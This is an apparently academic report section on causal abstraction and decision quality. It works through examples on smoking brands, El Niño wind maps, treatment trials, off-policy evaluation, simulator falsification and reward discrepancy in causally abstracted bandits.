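An approximate version of causal feature learning can address the complaint about the brands without using utilities. The brands' probabilities differ by at most .004, while each brand differs from not smoking by about .25 in the chance of dying between 70 and 89, so a tolerance of, say, .05 would merge the brands and nothing else. Utilities still matter in choosing the tolerance. If death before 50 had a utility of −1,000,000 for smokers of any brand, Marlboro's extra .002 risk of it would lower expected utility by 2,000, and the difference between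 the brands would no longer be trivial.

Merging early and late death into one outcome, "under 50, or 90 and over", doesn't lead to a worse choice of habit. Whatever the person smokes, half the deaths in the merged outcome are early and half are late. For Marlboro, the merged outcome has an average utility of (−950 + 2150) / 2 = 600 and a probability of .052, so it contributes 31.2 to the expected utility. The two separate outcomes contribute the same total, −24.7 + 55.9 = 31.2. An agent who knows the even split therefore computes the right expected utility for every habit and has no regret. Kinney and Watson are still right that the merged outcome is an odd scientific category, and a record that somebody died "under 50, or 90 and over" would hardly help a doctor.

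The same reasoning applies whenever the strict rules of causal feature learning hold. Merged outcomes have equal probabilities under every option, so an agent needs only their average utility. Merged options have identical effects, so they are equally good if only the outcome matters. But if two drugs have the same effects and one costs more, causal feature learning still merges them, and the recommendation to "take the drug" doesn't specify which one to buy. The pragmatic version keeps the cheaper drug separate if it is the best option.

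### Testing the rule for options

The rule puts the two brands in one class because neither is best, not because they are similar. Suppose the person enjoys smoking enough to add 200 to every utility in the rows for the two brands. The expected utilities become 1972.0 for Marlboro, 1929.3 for other brands and 1947.05 for not smoking. Marlboro is now the best option, so the rule puts it in a class of its own and merges other brands with not smoking. The two brands are still as similar as before, since their effects on lifespan are unchanged and their expected utilities still differ by about 43.

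The rule also does not account for how bad an inferior option is. If we return to the original utilities and add a poison that always kills before 50, its expected utility is −1000, far below the 1729.3 of other brands. The rule still merges the poison with both brands because all three fall short of η.

Kinney and Watson describe the coarse variable in their example as "smoker" or "non-smoker". If the poison is included, its values would be "best option" and "anything else", and setting it to "anything else" could mean a normal smoker's lifespan or certain early death. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, regard this kind of ambiguity as typical of aggregated variables. Total cholesterol also has it. The ambiguity doesn't matter to an agent who can choose not to smoke and only wants the best of these options, but it may make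 the coarse variable useless for another task.

### The algorithm

Kinney and Watson's algorithm starts from observed pairs of options and outcomes, together with the agent's utility for each pair.

1. Fit a regression that predicts utility from the option. The fitted value estimates the average utility among the cases in which that option occurred.
2. Group options with similar fitted values, using any clustering algorithm.
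3. For each outcome, list the utility it would have with each option in the data.
4. Group outcomes with similar lists.

The algorithm that Chalupka and colleagues used for the climate data also begins with a regression, but it predicts the effect itself and groups causes with similar average effects. This is only a rule of thumb, because two causes can have the same average effect but different probabilities for particular outcomes. They accepted the risk because estimating whole distributions over detailed maps is much harder. Kinney and Watson avoid this problem because expected utility is itself an average.

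The definition yields at most two classes, but the grouping in step 2 separates options with different expected utilities even if none of them is best. This grouping is meant as a first stage, after which the agent tries out each group by intervention, calculates its expected utility and merges all the groups that fall short of the maximum.

The result can therefore depend on how many groups the first stage produces. Suppose the observed averages equal the true expected utilities of the four options, which are −1000, 1729.3, 1772.0 and 1947.05. A common clustering algorithm, k-means, minimises the squared distances within groups. With three groups, it puts the poison in one, the two brands in another and not smoking in the third, and the second stage then recovers the classes in the definition. With two groups, it separates the poison from everything else, which merges the best option, not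 smoking, with the two inferior brands. The definition was designed to prevent such a merger. Somebody who picks at random from the better group has an expected utility of about 1816, and so a regret of about 131.

### What the measure-zero result establishes

The first stage uses observations, but the agent needs to know what happens under intervention, which can differ if a hidden factor influences both the choice of option and the outcome. Kinney and Watson prove a counterpart of the Causal Coarsening Theorem for this situation. With measure-zero exceptions, two options with exactly the same observed expected utility are either both best or both inferior under intervention, so the agent would need only one experiment for each observed class.

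The proof treats the probabilities as variables. Two options have equal observed expected utilities only if the probabilities of the hidden factor's states satisfy a polynomial equation. If the options differ under intervention in a way that breaks the rule, some choices of probabilities do not satisfy the equation, so by a standard result in algebra, the set of choices that do has zero volume.

This guarantee is weaker than it appears. Unless the utilities alone force a tie, the distributions that make two observed expected utilities exactly equal form a measure-zero set. For almost every distribution, then, each observed class contains one option, so the theorem holds because there is nothing to merge, and it saves no experiments. The full Causal Coarsening Theorem at least considers only distributions that share certain classes. Kinney and Watson's result is closer to a preliminary theorem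 that Chalupka and colleagues proved before it, which lacks this restriction.

Real data contain near ties. The algorithm groups them together, but the theorem does not cover them. Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill and half are severely ill. Treatment A cures 70 percent of mild cases and 30 percent of severe ones, while treatment B cures 80 percent of mild cases and 50 percent of severe ones. Doctors tend to give A to mild cases, so 70 percent of the patients on A are mildly ill, compared with 30 percent of those on B.

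| Treatment | Observed cure rate | Cure rate if everyone receives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | .7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58 | .5 × .7 + .5 × .3 = .50 |
| B | .3 × .8 + .7 × .5 = .59 | .5 × .8 + .5 × .5 = .65 |

If the utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, A and B have almost the same observed expected utility, so a clustering algorithm could easily put them in one group. A doctor who then picks A has a regret of .15. Slightly different percentages would give nearly the same result, so cases like this take up volume in the space of possible percentages.

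Kinney and Watson caution that measure-zero results matter only to people who accept that Lebesgue measure describes how the possible distributions are themselves distributed. They claim only that their method is equal to causal feature learning in this respect.

### The simulation

To compare the two algorithms, Kinney and Watson simulated a cause C and an effect E that can each be −2, −1, 1 or 2. Two hidden coin tosses determine C, and one of them also influences E. The table gives the probabilities of E for each observed value of C, and the expected utilities under the agent's utility function.

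| C | E = −2 | E = −1 | E = 1 | E = 2 | Observed expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | .248 | .189 | .315 | .248 | 2.25 |
| −1 | .252 | .248 | .248 | .252 | 4.50 |
| 1 | .252 | .248 | .248 | .252 | 7.50 |
| 2 | .248 | .315 | .189 | .248 | 2.25 |

C = −1 and C = 1 have the same probabilities in every column, so causal feature learning should merge them. Their expected utilities differ, however, because utility depends on the option as well as the outcome. With E = 2, for example, the utility is 0 if C is −1 and 9 if C is 1. The pragmatic algorithm should instead merge C = −2 with C = 2, whose expected utilities are equal. For the effect, causal feature learning should merge E = −2 with E = 2, which are equally likely for each value of C, while the pragmatic algorithm should merge E = −1 with E = 1, which have equal utilities for each value of C.

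With 10,000 samples, each algorithm found the classes it was designed to find. The estimated probabilities were within about .02 of the expected ones for causal feature learning and within .01 for the pragmatic algorithm. Kinney and Watson conclude that their pragmatic algorithm gives the more appropriate coarse description for this agent because it groups equally desirable states. The experiment did not measure the regret of an agent who acts on either model.

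That regret depends on what the agent knows about the detailed options. An agent who treats C = −1 and C = 1 as a single option, and sets either with equal probability, gets an expected utility of about 6.0, while the best available is about 7.5, so the regret is 1.5. But an agent who keeps the original utility table can combine it with the merged probabilities, see that C = 1 is better, and have no regret. Causal feature learning does badly only if the agent discards the utility table along with the detailed values of C.

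The simulation is also an exception to the Causal Coarsening Theorem. The published probabilities and the model's formula together determine how the hidden coin toss affects E. From these, the probability of E = −1 is about .19 when an intervention sets C to −1 and .32 when it sets C to 1. Causal feature learning therefore merges two values of C that have different effects, and an experimenter who tested only one of them would not notice. The mistake is harmless for this agent because E = −1 and E = 1 are equally good.

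### El Niño with and without a utility function

Chalupka and colleagues used 13,140 wind maps and 13,140 sea temperature maps of the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each map is a weekly average, and the weeks overlap, so successive maps are very similar. The researchers set the algorithm to find four classes of wind and four of temperature, without giving it the dates of El Niño events.

One temperature class consisted mainly of El Niño conditions. About 75 percent of its maps passed the usual threshold, half a degree above normal in a standard region of the Pacific. About 85 percent of the maps in another class showed La Niña, the opposite cold phase. El Niño occurred only when winds along the equator were unusually westerly, and then about a quarter of the time. Clustering the temperature maps without the wind data separated these phases less well. The authors warn against treating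 the classes as established causes and effects, because the data are observational and sea temperature also influences the wind.

Kinney and Watson reanalysed the data for an imaginary agent who wants the sea to be at 26°C. With temperature y, rounded to a tenth of a degree, the utility is

u = −1 + (1 / √(.02π)) · exp( −(y − 26)² / .02 ).

(The published formula omits the minus sign in the exponent. Without it, 26°C would be the worst temperature.) The agent's preference is extremely narrow. Utility is 2.99 at 26.0°C, 1.42 at 26.1°C and −0.46 at 26.2°C. At 26.5°C it is practically at its minimum of −1, so the agent is indifferent between 26.5°C and 30°C.

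The pragmatic algorithm, again set to find four classes, identified only one distinct wind pattern, an extreme version of the westerly winds associated with El Niño. The outcomes that accompanied it were mostly bad. Kinney and Watson interpret this result as the view of an agent who is highly averse to El Niño and relatively unconcerned about other weather patterns.

The reanalysis shows that adding a utility function can change the classes considerably. It provides no evidence about decisions, because nobody can set the winds over the Pacific and the study does not compare the results of acting on the two models. An agent who could only respond to the weather, say by moving a fishing fleet, would face a different task with different options. The choice of 26°C may also matter a good deal, since an agent who preferred much warmer water might have little reason to single out El Niño as bad.

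### Does the method discover anything about the system?

Kinney and Watson consider the objection that their method makes causal feature learning trivial. If we have to tell an algorithm what an agent cares about, its output may only reflect those interests and reveal nothing about the system. They reply that scientific discovery is fundamentally goal-oriented, including the discovery of which coarse states of a system are important.

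The objection is correct about outcomes, because the pragmatic rule merges them by utility alone and the agent could apply it before collecting any data. But the objection is wrong about options. In the smoking example, Marlboro has the highest utility in every age range, so somebody who knew only the utilities would smoke Marlboro. Not smoking is best because of how smoking affects lifespan, which is a fact about the world. Still, the final classes contain little information about that effect, since they show which option is best for this agent and would be the same if smoking were ten times as deadly.

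Causal feature learning also depends on someone's interests, though to a lesser degree. Chalupka rejects the idea of a uniquely true set of coarse variables and calls such variables task-specific. An insect may need to divide what it sees by brightness and motion, while a human needs faces and objects. The classes of Pacific wind would probably change if the effect of interest were average income in the United States instead of sea temperature. But "task" here means the choice of a cause and an effect to study. Once two researchers agree on those, the probabilities determine the classes. Under Kinney and Watson's method, the researchers could still get different classes because they assign different utilities to warm water.

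*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) partly supports the goal-oriented view. In its example, X₁ influences Y₁, Y₂ influences X₂, and the coarse variables are the average of the X's and the average of the Y's. Somebody who can change only X₁ will find that the X average affects the Y average, while somebody who can change only Y₂ will find that the Y average affects the X average. The paper concludes that even the direction of causation between coarse variables depends on which actions are available. The coarse causal model therefore depends on what an agent can do, but not on what the agent wants. Two people who can both change only X₁ will agree that the X average affects the Y average, even if one wants the Y average to rise and the other wants it to fall.

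## What the recommended actions are scored against

The example of the three treatments gave the true recovery rates, so anyone could calculate each model's regret. In practice, someone has to find out how good the recommended actions are by trying them, estimating their value from records of past decisions, or computing it in the reference model.

Comparing two models' regret on one task requires only the values of the two actions they recommend. Each model's regret is the value of the best action minus the value of the action it recommends, so the best action's value cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. If the models recommend the same action, the difference is zero and no values need to be measured.

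### Trying the actions

The most direct method is a randomised trial. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a standard formula for the number of people needed per treatment to tell a success rate of p₁ from one of p₂:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.960 corresponds to 5 percent significance, so a trial of two equally good treatments has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference. The value 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

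| Recovery rates | Calculation | Patients per treatment | Loss per patient from choosing the worse treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| .60 and .20 | 7.85 × .40 / .16 | 20 | .40 |
| .60 and .58 | 7.85 × .4836 / .0004 | about 9,490 | .02 |

The first row is realistic. *Comparative Study of Exchange Nailing and Augmentative Plating for Treating Aseptic Nonunion*, a trial of two operations for broken thigh bones that had failed to heal, assumed success rates of .20 and .60 and calculated that 90 percent power required 26 patients per operation.

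The second row shows the comparison needed to choose between models A and B when only recovery matters. A recommends the treatment with a recovery rate of .58, and B the one with .60. Establishing that B is better by .02 takes almost 19,000 patients. If B's treatment has side effects as bad as a .35 drop in the recovery rate, the trial only has to show that its advantage in recovery is smaller than .35. The true advantage is .02, which is .33 below that threshold, so 35 patients per treatment are enough. Trials therefore need fewer patients when the choice of model matters a lot than when it hardly matters.

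Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, argue for planning trials around regret instead of significance and power. They call a rule for choosing treatments ε-optimal if its expected regret is at most ε, whatever the true success rates are. If two treatments differ by no more than ε, either choice meets this condition, so the trial doesn't need to tell them apart. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference that matters to patients, which one study of blood pressure drugs put at .15.

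This makes trials much smaller. Suppose a doctor simply chooses the treatment with the higher recovery rate in the trial. About 145 patients per treatment are then enough, by a normal approximation, to keep the expected regret at or below .01 whatever the true recovery rates are. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) likewise reports that trials planned for near-optimal choices need far fewer patients than conventional ones.

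But a small loss per patient can add up. If 100,000 people need treatment, a difference of .02 means 2,000 recoveries. In *Clinical trial size* (1988), Haybittle reports that cancer statisticians at a meeting considered small improvements in survival worthwhile and called for trials of more than 1,000 patients to detect them. The right ε depends partly on how many people the decision will affect.

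Trials also leave some of their participants worse off. If 20 patients receive the treatment with a recovery rate of .20 instead of the one with .60, about eight fewer recover. And a trial tests only the actions it includes, so a new task may require a new trial.

### Estimating the value from past decisions

Hospitals and companies often have records of what they did and what happened next. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each kind of case. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) defines a policy's value as the average reward it produces. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from data collected under another. Here, the policy being evaluated is to do what the model recommends.

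The simplest estimator weights each record by how much more likely its action is under the new policy than it was under the old one. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (2023) traces this method to a paper by Horvitz and Thompson from 1952. For n records with case features xᵢ, actions aᵢ and utilities uᵢ, the estimated value of a new policy π is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ),

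where π₀ is the old policy. This is the *inverse-probability estimator*.

It can correct the misleading cure rates in the earlier example, where doctors gave treatment B to 30 percent of mild cases and 70 percent of severe ones, and treatment A to the rest. Among 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill, the records for treatment B are as follows.

| Severity | Patients on B | Cured | Weight | Weighted cures |
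|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 150 | 120 | 1/.3 | 400 |
| Severe | 350 | 175 | 1/.7 | 250 |

The estimated cure rate if everyone receives B is (400 + 250) / 1,000 = .65, which is correct. The same calculation for A gives .50, also correct, although the unweighted cure rates were almost equal at .59 and .58.

This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Without the column for severity, the best available weight is 1/.5 for every patient, and the estimates go back to .59 and .58. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) points out that nobody can test this assumption from the records alone. The assumption holds if the old policy chose actions at random with known probabilities that depended only on recorded features.

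The other main assumption is *overlap*, which means that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take in the same kind of case. If it had no chance of taking an action, the records contain no evidence about that action. If it had only a small chance, the estimator is still right on average but varies widely from one set of records to another.

Suppose a model recommends a treatment that has a recovery rate of .60 and that doctors gave to a random 1 percent of patients. In 10,000 records, about 100 patients received it, and each has a weight of 100. The estimated recovery rate has a standard error of about .077, so it could easily come out at .52 or .68. If doctors had given the treatment to half the patients, the standard error would be about .009.

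There are several ways to reduce this variance:

- Divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In the example, this gives the average recovery rate of the 100 treated patients and cuts the standard error to about .049. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) notes that this version is more stable but no longer exactly unbiased.
- Cap the weights, a common technique that *Double Clipping* (2023) tries to improve. The cap introduces bias. With a cap of 50 in the example, the estimate would average .30 instead of .60.
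- Predict each outcome with a separate model and use the weights only to correct its errors. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) describes this *doubly robust* estimator. It helps most when the predictions are accurate.

None of these methods can supply missing evidence. *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing* (2023) notes that companies often set prices with little randomness, so old and new pricing policies may barely overlap. More randomness would make the records more useful, but it would also give more people an action that seems worse. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori and Ushiku, 2026) lists new actions, scarce data and old policies without randomness as cases that existing methods can't handle. It proposes borrowing records from elsewhere, such as other hospitals,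 which helps only if those places are similar enough.

Records are therefore best for judging models that recommend familiar actions, and are of little use when a model recommends something nobody has tried.

### Computing the value in the reference model

A reference model can give a value for any action it represents, including new ones, without putting patients at risk. But the model's errors carry over into the score. Suppose the reference model gives the first treatment a recovery rate of .56 instead of the true .60. If only recovery matters, the second treatment seems best, so model A appears to have no regret and model B a regret of .02. In fact, model A has a regret of .02 and model B has none. With a penalty of .35 for side effects, the same error doesn't change which model scores better.

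This method also requires part of the comparison that scoring by actions was supposed to avoid. If the total-cholesterol model recommends bringing a patient's total to medium, the assessor still needs an intervention map to determine which diets the recommendation corresponds to. But the assessor doesn't need to check other interventions, or outcomes that do not affect utility.

The reference model itself needs testing, but records can test it only partly. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) studies detailed simulators that predict how a real system will respond to actions. It shows that even unlimited records can't prove such a simulator correct without further assumptions, such as that the records include every factor that influences both actions and outcomes. This is because nobody observes what would have happened under a different action, such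 as giving a patient another treatment.

Records can still be enough to prove a simulator wrong. Suppose 70 percent of patients received a treatment and 60 percent of those recovered. If everyone had received it, the recovery rate would have been at least .7 × .6 = .42, even if none of the other patients had recovered, and at most .42 + .30 = .72, if all of them had. A simulator that predicts .80 for the same population must be wrong, whatever the reasons for the doctors' choices. A prediction of .50 may be right or wrong, since it falls within these bounds.

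Cornish and Taufiq's team extended this reasoning to sequences of treatments and tested Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology. They used hospital records of 11,677 patients with sepsis, setting aside 5 percent of them to choose which predictions to test. They tested 1,442 hypotheses about 14 quantities and rejected at least one hypothesis for 10 of those quantities. For example, Pulse consistently gave skin temperatures that were too low and blood sodium values that were too high.

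They also found that comparing a simulator's output with the records can mislead. In one pair of cases, Pulse's predictions of blood bicarbonate looked closer to the records in the case where the test proved them wrong than in the case where it did not. An assessor who used Pulse to score treatments for sepsis would have reason to distrust any utility function that depended on the 10 quantities, and could not assume the other four were accurate.

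### Measuring resemblance to the real system

Judging models by resemblance still requires real evidence, because the reference model may be wrong. To connect models with reality, Rischel and Weichwald define an *implemented model* as a causal model with a procedure for measuring its variables and a physical way to carry out each intervention. They then describe a two-player game for measuring its error. This report calls the players the tester and the guesser.

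1. The tester chooses an intervention and tells the guesser which one it is.
2. The tester secretly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the tester carries out the intervention and measures the real outcome. On tails, the tester draws an outcome from the model's predictions.
3. The guesser sees the outcome and states a probability p that it is real.
4. The guesser scores 1 + log₂ p if the outcome is real and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it is not.

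Always answering ½ earns 0. The best strategy is to state the true probability that the outcome is real, given its value. This strategy's average score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between reality and the model's predictions, which is the square of the Jensen-Shannon distance.

The total-cholesterol model predicts a heart disease risk of .61 at medium total cholesterol. If every available diet raises LDL, the real risk is .8. When the guesser sees a patient with heart disease, the best answer is then .8 / (.8 + .61), or about .57. For a patient without it, the best answer is .2 / (.2 + .39), or about .34. The average score is about .032 per round, and its square root is the distance of .18 found earlier.

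The game can require a lot of data. It takes roughly 700 rounds to show that this average score is above zero with 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, and half of those rounds need a real patient. If the real risk is .60 and the model predicts .58, it takes about 76,000 rounds. These figures assume the guesser plays perfectly. A worse guesser has a lower average score, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The tester must also repeat the game for every intervention to find the largest error.

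Rischel and Weichwald's framework makes it possible to reuse the results. Let e(M) be the best average score against a tested model M, for the intervention on which M does worst. If an abstraction M′ has a Jensen-Shannon error of ε relative to M, then

√e(M′) ≤ √e(M) + ε.

For example, if e(M) is .01 and ε is .2, then √e(M′) is at most .1 + .2 = .3, so the best average score against M′ is at most .09. This is the limit given earlier for the gap between an abstraction and the real system, written in terms of the game's scores. Establishing it requires no new experiments.

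The limit holds only if M′ inherits its measurements and interventions from M. Measuring a coarse variable must mean measuring the detailed variables and applying the state map. Carrying out a coarse intervention must mean choosing a detailed one at random, using the probabilities in the intervention map, and carrying that out. If 8 in 11 diets raise LDL under the intervention map, but a clinic prescribes only diets that do, the limit doesn't apply to the clinic.

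It can also be unclear what counts as carrying out a detailed intervention. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that causal abstraction leads to an infinite regress, because the intervention map explains coarse interventions in terms of detailed ones, but linking those to real actions seems to require a still more detailed model, and so on. They consider artificial neural networks an exception, because setting a neuron's activation has a clear meaning. An implemented model stops the regress by specifying a physical procedure, but people can disagree about whether it is the right procedure.

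Rischel and Weichwald remark that M′ may be closer to reality than M even when ε is above zero. Suppose the real recovery rate is .60, the reference model predicts .70, and the abstracted model predicts .62. The abstracted model differs from the reference model by .08 but from reality by only .02. But by the triangle inequality, √e(M′) is at least ε − √e(M), so if ε is more than twice √e(M), M′ must be further from reality than M is.

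Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which coarsening a model corrects its predictions. X₃ is the sum of two independent variables, X₁ and X₂, plus some noise. Some real actions fix both X₁ and X₂. If any action that fixes X₁ counts as an intervention on X₁, the detailed model is wrong about these actions, because it predicts that X₂ will keep varying as usual. A coarse model that contains only the sum X₁ + X₂ and X₃ makes correct predictions for all the available actions, because X₃ depends on the sum in the same way whichever variables an action fixes. However, the coarse model does not meet a standard definition of an exact abstraction of the detailed one.

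## Why a small abstraction error can still lead to the wrong action

An abstracted model with little or no error can lead to the wrong action even if its reference model is exactly right. The abstracted model may be too coarse to distinguish between the available actions, or the values assigned to its coarse outcomes may not match the values of the original outcomes. A small error can also reverse the order of two actions that are almost equally good, while a much larger error elsewhere may not affect the choice.

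### A model with no error and no information

In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) imagine two laboratories that model the effects of smoking. Lab A's model has three variables: smoking, tar deposits and lung cancer. Non-smokers have no tar deposits, and 80 percent of smokers have them. The risk of lung cancer is .1 without tar and .4 with it, so for smokers it is .2 × .1 + .8 × .4 = .34. Lab B's model has only smoking and a health variable with two values. One of these values, here called "poor health", corresponds to lung cancer in Lab A's model.

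| | Lung cancer in Lab A's model | Poor health in Lab B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Not smoking | .10 | .60 |
| Smoking | .34 | .80 |

Lab B's model has an error of about .385 as an abstraction of Lab A's model. The error is a Jensen-Shannon distance computed with natural logarithms, so it can be at most about .83. Lab A could reduce the error to zero by choosing a model with a single variable that has only one possible value. The state map would then send every detailed outcome to that value, and the model would assign it probability 1.

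Suppose somebody is deciding whether to smoke and cares only about avoiding lung cancer. Lab B's model greatly overstates the risk, but it ranks not smoking first, so a person who follows it has no regret. The one-state model can't distinguish smoking from not smoking, so a person who relies on it and decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of (.34 − .10) / 2 = .12.

Any measure that translates the reference model's outcomes before comparing them gives the one-state model an error of zero, whether or not it uses the Jensen-Shannon distance. An algorithm that can choose its own coarse variables and minimises only this kind of error may therefore settle on a useless model. Zennaro and colleagues propose four measures for different purposes, and this is the only one that is always zero for a one-state model.

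A less extreme model can be informative about one outcome but useless for another. In the second version of the cholesterol example, a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease can have zero error, but it gives no reason to prefer a diet that raises LDL to one that raises HDL. Someone who cares equally about avoiding heart disease and Disease 1 and picks between these diets at random has an expected regret of (.9 − .2) / 2 = .35.

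### When an exact abstraction changes the best action

A *multi-armed bandit* is a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions with random rewards and learns from experience which one has the highest average reward. In *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits*, Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues (2024) study bandits in which each action is an intervention in a causal model and the reward is one of the model's variables. They link a detailed bandit to a coarser one through an abstraction, and ask how an agent can use what it learned from the detailed bandit in the coarser one.

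Zennaro and colleagues prove that an agent who finds the best action in the detailed model, translates it with the intervention map, and keeps choosing the result can end up with the wrong action, even when the abstraction is exact. An agent who instead uses the coarse model to choose an action will also have regret in the detailed model if the best action differs between the two.

A simple counterexample has two actions and a reward of 0 or 1. The expected rewards of the actions are .62 and .38. The abstraction swaps the names of the actions and also swaps the rewards, so a reward of 1 in the detailed model becomes 0 in the coarse model. Because .62 and .38 add up to 1, the coarse model's predictions still match the translated ones exactly. But the better action in the detailed model translates to the worse action in the coarse model, which has an expected reward of .38.

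This abstraction treats failure as success. Requiring the state map to keep rewards in the same order rules it out, but that requirement isn't enough to prevent wrong actions. In an invented example, a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing, while a safe option always pays 1. The gamble is better because its expected payoff is 2. The coarse model is identical except that it records the payoff of 10 as 2. This keeps the rewards in order but lowers the gamble's expected payoff to 0.4, so the coarse model favors the safe option.

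The state map sends payoffs of 0, 1 and 10 to 0, 1 and 2, which preserves their order and keeps them distinct. The coarse model correctly predicts that the gamble produces the outcome labelled "2" with probability .2, so its error is zero. But an agent who takes the labels for payoffs will value the gamble at .2 × 2 = .4 and choose the safe option, with a regret of 1. The error measure does not detect this because it compares the coarse model with outcomes the state map has already translated, changing the payoff from 10 to 2.

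This mistake is easy to repair. An agent who remembers that "2" stands for a payoff of 10 will still choose the gamble. No such repair is possible in the other counterexample from Zennaro and colleagues, which merges two rewards:

| | Reward 1 | Reward 1.1 | Reward 1.2 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | .25 | .35 | .40 | 1.115 |
| Action 2 | .45 | .10 | .45 | 1.100 |

The coarse model recodes rewards of 1 and 1.1 as 0 and a reward of 1.2 as 1. Its predicted probabilities of a coarse reward of 1, .40 for Action 1 and .45 for Action 2, are exactly right. These probabilities are also the coarse expected rewards, so using the model leads to choosing Action 2, although Action 1's original expected reward is .015 higher.

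Giving the coarse rewards more realistic values doesn't help. If the top reward stays at 1.2 and the merged one has the value v, the expected rewards are .6v + .48 for Action 1 and .55v + .54 for Action 2. Action 1 has the higher expected reward only if v is above 1.2, but v stands for rewards of 1 and 1.1. The merged outcome is worth about 1.06 on average under Action 1 and 1.02 under Action 2, and no single value can represent both. Both merging rules described earlier forbid this merger. The two rewards have different utilities, which violates Kinney and Watson's rule, and they are not equally likely under each action, which violates the rule of causal feature learning.

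### Reward discrepancy

To detect such cases, Zennaro and colleagues add a second measure, the *reward discrepancy* s. It is the largest difference, over all actions, between the original distribution of rewards and the distribution after translation. The abstraction error e is the largest difference between the translated distribution and the coarse model's prediction.

They measure both with a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages the squares of the distances that probability has to move and then takes the square root. Unlike the Jensen-Shannon distance, it takes account of how far apart two rewards are, and it is never smaller than the difference between the two expected rewards. Translation can therefore change an action's expected reward by at most s, and the coarse model's error can change it by at most e more. The best action is sure to stay the best if

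e + s ≤ ½ × (expected reward of the best action − expected reward of the next best).

In the worst case, the best action loses e + s and the next best gains as much, so together they close a gap of twice that size. (If the two sides of the formula are equal, the actions may end up tied.) All three examples have an abstraction error of zero but fail the condition because of their reward discrepancy:

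| Example | Half the gap between the actions | Reward discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names and rewards | .12 | .49 |
| Payoff of 10 recorded as 2 | .5 | 3.58 |
| Merged rewards, recorded as 0 and 1 | .0075 | .83 |

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the coarse model recorded the payoff of 10 as 6, the reward discrepancy would be about 1.79, far above .5, but the gamble's expected payoff would be 1.2, still higher than the safe option's. If the coarse model keeps every reward at its original value, the reward discrepancy is zero. An exact abstraction then gives the correct expected reward for every action, so the best action can't change.

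An agent that repeatedly takes a mistranslated best action incurs the loss in every round. Zennaro and colleagues consider two alternatives to the shortcut. In one, the agent copies the detailed agent's actions while that agent is still learning. Early on, this gives unbiased information about the coarse rewards. But the detailed agent eventually settles on its own best action, so copying it indefinitely works only if that action's translation is also the best coarse action.

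The other option is to transfer the estimated rewards and start further learning from them. The agent discards an action only if it still looks worse after allowing for sampling error and errors from the abstraction. In a small simulation, this method did better than learning from scratch when the detailed rewards were 0, 1 and 2, but worse when they were .4, .5 and 10. The methods beat learning from scratch in a simulation of online advertising. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (2025) builds another learning algorithm on the same two measures.

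### Errors matter when they change the ranking

A coarse model's predictions usually contain some error, even if the model keeps every reward at its original value. The error leads to a wrong action only if it changes which action ranks highest. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) studies this for models that decide which individuals to treat. The *effect* of a treatment on people with certain characteristics is their average outcome with the treatment minus their average outcome without it. A model can make the right decisions without estimating the sizes of these effects accurately, as long as it puts each effect on the correct side of a threshold.

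In one example, a firm sends an offer to a customer if the offer would raise the probability of a purchase by at least 1 percentage point. If the true effect is 3 points, the firm should send it. A model that estimates the effect at 7 points leads the firm to do so, while one that estimates it at 0.5 points leads the firm not to, although the second estimate is closer to the truth.

Fernández-Loría and Provost use this to argue that biased data can sometimes be better for decisions than unbiased data. A randomised experiment gives unbiased estimates, but they vary a lot because experiments are expensive and therefore often small. A firm's ordinary records are plentiful, but they may be biased because the firm chose whom to target. The invented figures below illustrate the argument for a true effect of 3 points, assuming normally distributed estimates. The typical error is the square root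 of the average squared error.

| Source of the estimate | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Typical error | Wrong decisions, threshold of 1 point | Wrong decisions, threshold of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiment | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Records that greatly understate the effect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 84% | 0% |
| Records that moderately understate it | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 16% | 0% |
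| Records that greatly overstate it | 7 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0% | 100% |

With a threshold of 1 point, the records that overstate the effect have the largest error but lead to the best decisions. More data of the same kind would also remove the wrong decisions in the third row, because the estimate would settle at 1.5 points, which is wrong but above the threshold. In the second row, more data would make wrong decisions more frequent.

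The last column shows how much this depends on the task. If the offer costs more, so that it is worth sending only when the effect is at least 5 points, the records that overstate the effect almost always lead to the wrong decision. The records that moderately understate the effect do at least as well as the small experiment at both thresholds, but a firm can't tell from its records alone how biased they are.

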